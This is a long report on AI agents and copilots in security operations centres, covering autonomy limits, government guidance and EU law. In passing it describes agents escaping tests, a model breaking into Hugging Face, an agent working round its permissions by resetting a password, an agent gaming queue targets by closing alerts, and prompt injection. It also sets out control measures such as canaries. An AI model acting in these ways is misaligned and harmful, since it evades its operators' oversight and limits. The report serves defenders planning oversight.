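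An agent should lose authority more quickly than it gains it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), promotion requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded consent, while demotion for a particular skill happens automatically when quality falls. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a waiting period before restoring authority, so that the agent doesn't repeatedly lose and regain it. A centre might suspend an agent's permission to isolate laptops after a failed release, a change of model or two wrongful isolations with the same cause.

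Suspending an agent's authority sends the work back to people. If the centre in the earlier example withdraws advance approval for its 240 reversible actions, its analysts will have 3.2 minutes for each request instead of 16, just when the agent is known to be making mistakes. They would then be most likely to approve bad requests. The centre could call in more staff, or have the agent stop proposing the less important actions until someone has found the fault. It needs to choose between these options before it grants the authority.

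### The dispute over full autonomy

Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* is an opinion article on behalf of Exaforce, which sells AI for SOCs. It argues that AI should be allowed to act because attackers now move too fast for teams that leave alerts waiting, and that AI can earn authority through a record of accurate conclusions. Its main example is Invisible Technologies, an Exaforce customer that cut its average investigation time by 95 per cent and saved the work of more than six full-time employees a month.

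Those are large savings, but they come from investigation. The article describes analysts at Invisible checking the evidence behind the tool's conclusions, but doesn't give the number of wrong conclusions or of actions taken without approval. Sophos has gone further and autonomously closes more than half of the cases in its managed service, which has over 60,000 customers. This shows that autonomous closure is commercially workable, but without a figure for missed attacks, it doesn't show how safe it is. Sophos, too, has a commercial interest because it sells the service.

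The argument from speed is partly right. A 12-minute queue is too long when an intruder reaches a second machine in 27 seconds, and hiring more analysts can't fix that. But the average intruder takes 29 minutes, which leaves enough time for human review if someone is on shift and decides promptly. Acting faster also doesn't guarantee better results. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped only about half as many attacks as human review.

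In *AI in the SOC*, an article published by Rowe, Dan Petrillo, a vice-president at BlueVoyant, calls complete autonomy the wrong goal. He argues that detection data is noisy and scattered, that missed attacks do too much damage, and that people must answer for decisions. BlueVoyant sells managed security services, so it benefits if customers believe they need experienced analysts. In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, a field chief technology officer at Splunk, which sells software to SOCs, expects that they won't become fully autonomous.

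Petrillo's best examples are failures in the data itself, such as a firewall update that breaks the program reading its logs, or months of missing records. An agent may take missing data as a sign that nothing is wrong, and someone has to work out what happened in the gap. A rule could stop the agent from closing alerts when a source stops sending data, but it wouldn't recover the missing evidence. The argument that AI makes mistakes is weaker, because people do too. Analysts in the Microsoft trial missed 17 per cent of one set of malicious emails when working without AI. Whether a person should approve an action depends on how many errors that person would catch, which may be very few when requests are small and frequent.

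*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a research survey from May 2026, reaches a similar conclusion to Petrillo's, finding that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work. Models have improved since then, but better models don't provide the missing measurements of wrongful actions in working centres.

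The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. The Exaforce article would keep people in charge of the decisions with the gravest consequences, and Petrillo would have AI take on alert triage. They differ mainly over routine, reversible actions, where Petrillo wants people to control execution and Exaforce would let a proven tool proceed. Exaforce has the better argument for isolating a laptop when the release process has been tested, since a wrongful isolation does little harm and people approving actions at scale catch few mistakes. Petrillo's caution is more persuasive when it comes to closing alerts, because a mistake may never be discovered.

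The Splunk article is right that a named leader, not an AI system, will have to explain a failure to the board. That leader can answer for the alerts an agent closes without approving each one, but only if they have the power to switch the agent off and enough analysts to take over the queue.

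## What cyber security agencies and standards bodies recommend

During 2026, several government cyber security agencies and standards bodies published advice on AI agents. These organisations have no products to sell, whereas the vendors arguing for and against full autonomy do. All the advice is voluntary, unlike the laws on AI, data protection and resilience, and some of it is still in draft.

### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

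On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, this was the alliance's first cyber security guidance on agents, and it contains more than 100 recommendations. The agencies wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that build, sell or run agents. It doesn't address SOCs in particular, and the agents in its examples buy goods, install updates and sort customer support tickets.

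ASD's ACSC and its partners distinguish agentic AI from generative AI. Generative AI creates text, images or other content for a person to use. Agentic AI connects a generative model to tools, data and memory so that it can plan and act without a person stepping in. This is roughly the difference between a copilot and an agent, but not quite the difference between advice and action. The read-only tool that Banstola and colleagues built is closer to an agent under this definition, although it only advises. A chat copilot falls largely outside the guidance, even if analysts accept every answer it gives.

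The agencies' strictest rule is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest considering whether a task needs an agent, because dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. For example, a SOC might fix a detection rule that raises 500 false alerts a day before buying an agent to close them.

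The agencies sort the risks into five groups. The SOC examples below are illustrations and don't come from the guidance.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | Example in a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | A phishing agent can also delete mail |
| Design and configuration | An unchecked component gets too much access, or old permissions stay in force | A new lookup tool inherits the power to disable accounts |
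| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to shorten the queue closes alerts without investigating |
| Structural | An error spreads between connected agents and tools | A triage agent invents a malicious address and a response agent blocks it |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action or who is responsible | Three agents handled an alert, and the logs don't show which one dismissed it |

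Copilots share some of these risks, such as excessive access. But when one agent passes its conclusion directly to another, no analyst can stop an error unless the designers build in a check.

The recommendations most relevant to advice concern accuracy. The agencies warn that a model may rely on its internal knowledge even when it has search tools, often without making this clear. They recommend confirming critical facts against several sources and requiring an agent to show where the key parts of its answer came from. Both measures would also help copilot users, as the made-up server owner in the pharmacy example shows.

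The agencies recommend graduated autonomy for agents that take action. An organisation starts an agent with restricted access, perhaps in a sandbox, and gives it more independence in stages while people keep overseeing it. The organisation uses continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw the agent's authority. But the guidance sets no error rate or number of test cases for moving to the next stage, so a SOC has to choose its own. The agencies also acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Because graduated autonomy depends on these evaluations, a SOC has good reason to expand an agent's authority slowly and keep a fixed upper limit on it.

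The agencies also insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. An agent that mistakes a production server for a test machine will probably also classify isolating it as too minor to need approval. An attacker who can manipulate the agent into taking an action may also be able to stop it from requesting approval. An instruction such as "ask an analyst if you are unsure" doesn't satisfy the rule because it leaves the decision to the agent. The SOC needs a written list of actions that require approval, enforced by software outside the model.

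The guidance lists resetting systems, deleting critical records and network egress (sending traffic out of the network) as examples of actions that may need approval because errors have serious consequences. Requiring approval for all egress would cause trouble in a SOC, because a triage agent sends traffic out whenever it looks up a suspicious address with an outside service. Restricting the agent to a few approved lookup services would control most of the risk without requiring an analyst to approve every search.

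### Australia's advice to defenders

*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, also from May 2026, deals with SOC work much more directly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it for chief information security officers and other senior security leaders. It covers every kind of AI, from features in existing products to agents, and how AI can be used in an incident from detection to recovery.

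The centre sees many uses for AI in an advisory role. AI can combine alerts, logs and other evidence into one account of an incident and draft updates for executives, which responders check before sending. Staff should compare its output with the evidence before they act. The centre lists over-reliance and oversight fatigue among the risks, and suggests asking vendors how their products prevent automation bias and show uncertainty. It also tells buyers to test a tool in their own environment with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, since a vendor's demonstration may include none of these.

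The advice allows a good deal of automated action. During a surge of incidents, AI may triage alerts and run several response playbooks in parallel "at machine speed", while people oversee high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, AI should propose containment for human review. It may start automated recovery, but a person must approve destructive or irreversible steps, such as restoring a system or rolling back data. Organisations should limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

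The centre's example of detection is a SOC whose platform correlates alerts and shows analysts the most important ones. Over time, the organisation comes to trust the platform to suppress false positives. The example doesn't cover how to check suppressed alerts, so a SOC that follows it would need to add its own sampling and planted attacks.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the centre's parent agency, returned to the subject in a notice on 24 July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. It wrote that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It also recommended having ways to interrupt an agent and setting explicit limits on what it may plan and carry out by itself. The notice is about agents, for organisations of all sizes, and mentions copilots mainly to contrast them with systems that act.

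### Following both at once

Suppose the office laptops at a water company start encrypting their files at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when one analyst is on call. An AI tool could run playbooks to isolate the affected laptops, disable the accounts logged in to them, or cut the link between the office network and the computers that control the pumps.

Read literally, the Five Eyes guidance would keep an agent out of this incident entirely, because it is serious, the company is critical infrastructure, and the logs contain sensitive information. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* would let the tool isolate laptops immediately while the analyst decides whether to cut the link to the pumps.

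Most of this conflict disappears if "low-risk" describes the action rather than the incident. Isolating an office laptop is a small, reversible step if the company has tested releasing it from isolation, even when the attack could be disastrous. The Five Eyes agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which leads to much the same permissions as the Australian test. Cutting off the pumps' control computers would fail both tests. Disabling accounts would need closer review, since one might belong to the engineer who can repair the pumps.

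Playbooks also reduce the conflict, because people have written and tested the steps. An agent that picks from a set of approved playbooks can still pick the wrong one, but it can't create a new one.

The Five Eyes document is also less absolute than its opening rule. Its conclusion describes low-risk tasks as the starting point, and it recommends that both several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions. Those approvals would be unnecessary if agents were always limited to low-risk work. The Australian Signals Directorate's July notice supports this reading, as it tells organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and access. But that notice comes from only one of the five countries, so it doesn't establish what the other agencies meant.

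The restriction to non-sensitive tasks is harder to reconcile with SOC work. Even an agent that investigates with read-only access may need login histories, private emails and records of weaknesses in the network. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* acknowledges that many security uses involve sensitive operational information and asks for controls such as minimal access and an audit trail. The July notice also recommends approval for sensitive actions, which implies that agents may sometimes carry them out. A SOC that gives an agent access to such records follows the Australian advice but departs from the literal Five Eyes rule. It should document its reasons and reduce the exposure where it can, for example by running the model in-house.

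The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", which is hard to reconcile with its advice on playbooks. Isolating a laptop changes its state, so if an analyst had to approve each isolation as it came up, no playbook could contain an attack at machine speed. The two recommendations are compatible only if a person can approve a type of action in advance. "Preapproved" seems to mean this, though the centre doesn't explain it. A water company that adopts this reading should record who approved each playbook, for which machines, and when that approval expires.

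Closing an alert could pass the Australian test even though a missed attack may go unnoticed, because it is a narrow action that a manager can approve in advance and an analyst can easily reverse. The Five Eyes recommendation to require approval where errors have serious consequences would cover some of these closures, but neither document lists alert closure as a high-impact action, so a SOC has to add it.

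The two documents are therefore compatible for containing threats on ordinary machines, provided the SOC has tested how to undo each action. They aren't fully compatible on sensitive data, and neither fully covers closed alerts.

The Five Eyes advice that agents should stop and ask for help when uncertain can also conflict with the need for speed. Stopping is a sensible default for an agent that approves purchases, but if an agent responding to ransomware stops, the damage continues until an analyst answers the phone. The company could define a small holding action for uncertain cases, such as isolating a laptop for 30 minutes, and have the agent call the analyst at the same time.

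The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the six agencies behind the guidance, has since warned about attackers' agents. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that on 30 November CISA advised organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack and to practise their response plans. A vice-president at Elastic, a vendor, told MeriTalk that defenders must automate because attackers do. Naming the right people takes little effort, and without it the on-call analyst at the water company may spend an hour looking for someone with the authority to cut the link.

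The US government expects more automation eventually. In October its acting federal chief information security officer, Michael Duffy, described a new working group on AI security governance. According to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*, Duffy wants a framework that improves decisions now and lets agencies "slowly move" towards machine-to-machine working.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST is preparing guidance that may give SOCs more detail. Its Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to managing security risk, to AI. The profile is for organisations in any sector and has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. SOC copilots and response agents fall under the first two because they need protection themselves and help defend the organisation.

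NIST has published the profile as a preliminary draft and asks for comments on its direction and content before preparing an initial public draft. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from 5 May, lists the initial public draft, another workshop, possibly a second public draft, and the final version as still to come. In August, NIST's page for *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the profile as a draft.

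In the slides, NIST presented three ways to cover agents: add a separate section, discuss agents under every heading of the framework, or revise only the headings where agents make the most difference. NIST preferred the last option because it keeps the existing structure. An organisation would find advice on an agent's identity alongside the advice on other identities, rather than in a separate section it might skip.

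The slides also include sample text on managing identities and credentials. It suggests that AI could advise by flagging unusual login activity that fixed rules miss, and that agents could act by automatically requiring an extra login check, revoking tokens, locking accounts or restricting access. It refers to a "high degree of autonomy" in applying defensive measures, and to working at machine speed against attacks that use AI.

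The sample text is more permissive than the Five Eyes guidance and sets no conditions about approval or reversal. It also groups together actions with very different consequences, from an extra login check to a locked account. However, NIST wrote the sample to illustrate where text about agents might go. At the same session, it asked participants whether the profile should cover human oversight, decision authority and control of high-risk actions. A vendor therefore can't fairly cite the sample as NIST's approval of automatic account lockouts.

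NIST is also preparing control overlays for AI systems. An overlay is a selection from its general catalogue of security controls, adapted to a particular use. NIST planned an overview and four volumes, covering predictive AI, generative AI, the development of secure AI systems, and agents. In May it was still drafting the overview and the predictive AI volume, and the outline scheduled the work for 2026 to early 2027. For the volume on agents, NIST will draw on more than 500 responses to a request for information on agent security.

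NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely the same as for any other software, even though copilots and agents fall under separate volumes on generative and agentic AI. Until the agent volume is ready, a SOC can start from the general catalogue and from NIST's design tenets for agent identity.

### When the agent causes the incident

A SOC also has to respond when an agent goes wrong, whether the agent is its own or another department's. NIST's main guide to incident response is Special Publication 800-61, last revised in 2025. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, says the guide is for the incident response teams of every organisation.

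MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update this guide for AI, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines. The distinction would matter if a SOC's agent isolated 400 healthy laptops. The response team would have to stop the agent and reconnect the laptops whatever the cause, but it would also investigate an intrusion if an attacker had planted a false instruction, rather than the agent mistaking an updater for malware. The possible second part could also cover a copilot whose wrong answer leads an analyst to isolate healthy laptops.

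NIST's plans build on a 14 May workshop with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants saw problems with isolating a single machine to contain an agent, because the agent may still be able to work through other tools and connected services. The response team may also have to revoke the agent's credentials. Participants also wanted records of an agent's reasoning and execution, since ordinary network and endpoint monitoring may miss a prompt injection. These records would help investigators but may contain passwords or personal data, so the SOC would have to restrict who can read them.

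Recent American documents on this subject use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make this change in official communications and other non-statutory documents. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Copilots and response agents therefore both count as "super intelligence" in a federal document, even if they are far less capable than an analyst.

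Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The order leaves older documents unchanged, and some agencies still used "AI" in early December, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A search for current American guidance therefore needs to include both terms.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* was one of the first documents to use the new wording. NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published it on 16 October, the date given in NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*. It contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents.

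NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their voluntary incident response practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. CISA singled out agents that are not yet in use and have "reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Developers test such agents on long tasks with little supervision, partly to find out what they can do, so an agent may break out of the test before anyone has decided whether it is safe to release. Several AI companies had reported such escapes over the summer. The agencies also drew on NIST's experience of testing frontier models securely, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

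The document says that its practices may also apply to organisations that deploy these agents, but it isn't a general guide for them. Five months earlier, CISA and the NSA had co-written the Five Eyes guidance, which gives deployers much more advice. An article in the National Law Review nevertheless describes the later document as the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents.

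The practices introduce the term "SI control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's rules, controls or security measures for limiting the task or maintaining human oversight. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Actions caused by prompt injection don't count, because the agencies treat the attacker's text as an instruction.

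If a SOC agent that isn't allowed to disable accounts resets an administrator's password to get the same result, that could be a control incident. If the agent did this because it was following instructions in a phishing email, the SOC would treat it as an ordinary cyberattack. If the agent had permission to isolate laptops and isolated the wrong one, the mistake might be neither, but the employee would be unable to work. A SOC that counted only control incidents would therefore miss many of its agent's harmful errors.

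Several of the practices would still be useful in a SOC. The National Law Review describes "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its intended limits. A SOC could create a fake administrator account that no legitimate task uses, and stop any agent that tries to use it. The agencies also recommend keeping records of refused actions. If an agent tries six ways around a permission rule and all six fail, it has caused no damage, but the attempts are a good reason to withdraw its authority.

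After an incident, the operator should pause similar agents and check whether they have the same fault. It should restart them only after confirming that monitoring, logs, permission limits and shutdown controls work. Replaying the incident can show whether the new controls would have caught it. If a SOC agent isolated the wrong machines, for example, the team could replay the alerts in a copy of its systems and check that the hourly limit now stops the agent.

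In TechRadar, a co-founder of Mitiga criticises the practices' choice of audience. By the co-founder's count, about half of the incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those victims was training or testing an agent at the time. The co-founder also points out that the practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but leave out identity systems and access tokens. Mitiga sells security products, but the omission matters to a SOC because its response agents act through their own accounts.

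### The OWASP list

OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, publishes lists of common security risks for software developers and testers. It has an earlier list for applications that use language models and now a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. ASD's ACSC and its partners list both as further reading, and recommend using OWASP's work to model threats before deploying an agent. They note that the earlier list focuses on weaknesses in language models and may not fully cover attacks specific to agents.

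The lists are voluntary and help a SOC decide what to test. The language-model list is the natural starting point for a copilot. A response agent needs both lists, because it has its model's weaknesses and can also misuse its tools.

### Advice and action compared

The advice on copilots is mostly about checking their output, and for agents it also includes limits on what they may do. Some of the documents are unfinished and may change.

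| Document | Status | Advice | Autonomous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Voluntary, May 2026 | Check critical facts against several sources | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only; a person approves high-impact actions |
| *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* | Voluntary, May 2026 | Check output against evidence before acting | Narrow, preapproved, reversible actions; a person approves high-impact ones |
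| Australian Signals Directorate notice | Voluntary, July 2026 | Little specific advice | Start with lower-risk uses and expand as assurance improves |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Draft | Sample text: AI flags unusual logins | Sample text: agents revoke tokens and lock accounts |
| NIST control overlays | In preparation | Volume planned on generative AI | Volume planned on agents |
| Update to NIST's incident response guide | Planned, no deadline | May cover harm from wrong output | Will cover incidents involving agents |
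| Practices from NIST, CISA and the NSA | Voluntary, October 2026 | Outside its main scope | Limit and monitor agents, and test the controls before a restart |
| OWASP lists | Voluntary | Risks of language-model applications | Risks of agentic applications |

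## What AI, data protection and resilience law requires

The agencies' advice is voluntary, but organisations in the European Union must also obey laws that apply to their security tools. None of these laws sets separate rules for copilots and agents. The AI Act classifies a tool mainly by its purpose. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Two cyber security laws, NIS2 and DORA, apply when an attack or outage disrupts a service, whether a person or an agent was at fault.

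### Critical infrastructure under the AI Act

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its purpose, as it does for certain uses in employment and critical infrastructure. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make the provider's intended purpose the only test of whether a system is on the Annex III list. Human involvement doesn't affect this, so a vendor can't take a product off the list by adding an "approve" button. A provider can exempt a listed system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, and may cite the human's role as evidence of that. But a tool that recommends an outcome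 in a specific case goes beyond preparatory work, and a system that profiles people can never be exempt. A copilot that gives verdicts would therefore be high-risk if its intended purpose were on the list.

Annex III covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These components, such as water-pressure monitors, directly protect the physical infrastructure or people's health and safety. Recital 55, an explanatory note in the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), excludes components intended solely for cyber security. In the Commission's draft, the component must also be for an operator that a member state has identified as critical.

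Most SOC tools fall under the cyber security exclusion, including some that act without approval. One of the European Commission's examples is an AI honeypot (a decoy system that attracts attackers) that identifies and neutralises threats in real time.

An agent that can reach industrial equipment is a harder case. The European Commission's web page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, excludes a tool that monitors an energy grid's networks for attacks, alerts security staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid. An agent that can disconnect a water company's pump controllers does more than alert staff and is not separate from the control systems, and a mistake could cut off the water.

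In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Under the amended Article 6, AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety count as safety components. The pump agent's vendor could cite recital 55, and a regulator could cite the new wording. A recital helps courts interpret an article but can't override it. The European Commission's draft guidelines predate the amendment, and the Commission acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A water company can avoid most of this uncertainty by limiting the agent's permissions to the office network.

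Under the European Commission's general rule, human involvement is supposed to be irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, but the Commission's examples give autonomy more weight. One describes a system that predicts power outages and warns the grid's control room. The Commission considers it outside the high-risk category partly because it doesn't act by itself. In practice, then, human involvement can affect whether a tool has a direct safety function. This makes an advisory tool used near industrial equipment easier to keep out of the high-risk category than an agent.

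### Tools that watch employees

SOC tools also monitor what staff do on their computers. Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission reads "and" as "or", so systematic monitoring alone may bring a tool within Annex III. The Commission's examples of behaviour include whether workers follow workplace rules, and it mentions employee risk profiling. Some insider-threat tools do this by scoring staff on how likely they are to steal data.

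However, the draft excludes systems that an employer uses solely to protect property and company assets. A tool that alerts the SOC when an engineer downloads 9,000 files at midnight should qualify for this exclusion. It would no longer qualify if managers started using its scores in appraisals, because the employer would not be using it solely for security. The exemption for minor tasks wouldn't be available either, because scoring individuals is usually profiling. An employer that changes a tool's purpose in this way can take on the legal duties of its provider.

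A vendor can't avoid the rules by splitting such a product into parts. If a triage agent passes scores to a separate personnel tool and the two together influence decisions about workers, the draft treats them as one system.

The Commission treats permanently suspending an account as ending the work relationship for people who find work through an online platform, and says that long or frequent suspensions may have a similar effect. A delivery company whose AI permanently blocks couriers suspected of sharing accounts therefore has more reason to seek legal advice than an office whose agent disables an employee's stolen login for a few hours, which doesn't end the employee's job.

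### What Article 14 requires, and when

If a tool is high-risk, its provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The official text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, and the 2026 amendments left this article unchanged. As *EU AI Act human oversight* explains, Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the overseer must have:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
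- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

The organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Oversight must also suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, although autonomy isn't the formal test of whether a system is high-risk.

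Article 14 mentions automation bias particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions. A high-risk copilot would therefore need protection against it as much as an agent that waits for approval. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes, and that the duty is hard to enforce. For example, a vendor might display a warning about over-reliance, but the warning wouldn't give analysts more time if their employer gives each of them 150 approval requests a shift.

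The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For regulated products and their safety components, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Security vendors often update their products, so much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the language model may well qualify, since it can greatly alter which attacks the product misses.

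Organisations that provide or use AI, including copilots and agents of every risk class, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The European Union weakened this duty in 2026, so an organisation doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amending regulation also includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess products, but this doesn't make an agent high-risk.

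### When suspending an account is a GDPR decision

Cornelia Kutterer, an AI researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations can draw on the GDPR when planning human oversight. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

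An agent that suspends an account processes personal data, such as login times and locations, and makes a decision about one person. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how seriously the suspension affects that person and whether a human played a real part in the decision.

Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the test is whether a decision significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its effects last, and whether it excludes or discriminates against them. Blocking an employee's email until lunch is unlikely to meet this test. Locking a freelance translator out of a client's system for three weeks, with the loss of three weeks' income, would probably meet it. An agent freezing a bank customer's account on the day the rent is due might also meet it, even if the bank restores the account the next morning.

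Dutch courts have considered a similar question about Uber drivers. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided that an automatic block on a driver's account was too brief to have a significant effect. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Article 22 did cover several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

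Data protection authorities likewise say that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An analyst who opens the login history, calls the account's owner and sometimes refuses the agent's request should meet this standard. An analyst who approves every request within seconds, as people with approval fatigue tend to, probably wouldn't. The organisation can use its logs as evidence, since they show how long each review took and how often analysts refused requests.

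Even a tool that only gives advice may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, calculating a copilot's risk score could be an automated decision if analysts suspend every account that scores above 90. The ruling concerned loans, so it is uncertain how far it extends to security.

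Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The recitals mention the security and reliability of a service as a reason for a law to authorise such decisions. But a general duty to keep systems secure doesn't clearly authorise an agent to make serious decisions about individuals. Consent is also a weak basis at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse.

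When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A simple precaution is to keep unreviewed account suspensions brief and show the locked-out person the phone number of someone who can restore access. This keeps most lockouts too short to have a significant effect.

### Who answers for a missed attack or an outage

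NIS2 is the EU's directive on cyber security in important sectors, including energy, transport, water and health. Each member state puts it into national law, so some details vary. The organisations it covers must take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage their security risks. Their management bodies must approve and oversee those measures, and can be liable if the organisation breaks these rules. Management bodies therefore remain responsible if they let an agent close alerts.

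No centre catches every intruder, so missing an attack isn't automatically a breach of NIS2. A regulator would ask whether the company's precautions were reasonable. Records showing that the company had planted test attacks, checked a sample of the alerts the agent closed and withdrawn the agent's authority after failures would be a much stronger defence than its vendor's 99.7 per cent agreement rate.

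NIS2 defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, which includes outages that an organisation causes itself. If an agent isolates a healthy server and seriously disrupts the service, the organisation may have to report it as it would an attack. It must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is normally due within a month of that notification.

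The directive doesn't specifically address when these deadlines start if an agent wrongly closes an alert. Suppose an agent closes an alert about an intruder as harmless on Monday, and an analyst discovers the mistake on Thursday. The company would say that it became aware on Thursday, but a regulator might argue that the company's own system had the evidence on Monday, especially if nobody had been checking the closures.

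The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. A firm that buys a technology service remains fully responsible for meeting its own legal obligations. This holds even if, for example, a bank's contract lets it sue its security provider over a missed attack. Providers of managed security services also have duties under NIS2.

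DORA explicitly allows firms to use automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during a cyberattack. It doesn't require an analyst to approve each isolation, but the firm must still manage the risk of isolating the wrong system. If an agent takes a payment service offline by mistake and the incident counts as major, the bank must send its first report within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

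### Singapore's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Singapore has a governance framework specifically for AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January and described it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. The framework is guidance, not law, and is meant for organisations of all kinds rather than SOCs specifically.

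Singapore's framework for agentic AI covers systems that can plan, reason and act autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Under the framework, an organisation first assesses and limits the risks, including by deciding which tools and data an agent may use and how independently it may work. The organisation then makes people accountable for the agent and decides when someone must approve its actions. The rest of the framework covers technical controls and what the agent's users need to know.

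A SOC that follows the framework has to consider which lockouts need approval, which the EU's AI Act doesn't specify for most security tools. In May, Singapore's media and technology regulator added case studies to the framework, along with new advice on automation bias, agents bought from other companies and several agents working together. The framework largely doesn't cover copilots that only answer questions.

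ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. It applies to both copilots and agents and sets no limits on autonomy. An organisation that follows it sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and the effects on people, monitors its systems and corrects problems. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. The standard is voluntary, though a customer can require certification in a contract.

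A certificate describes the organisation's processes and gives no error rate for its agent. A hospital whose agent misses 30 per cent of attacks could still be certified if the hospital had assessed and accepted that risk under its own rules. Certification doesn't replace EU legal duties, although the records it requires could help a hospital show a regulator that it had taken reasonable care.

### A hospital administrator locked out

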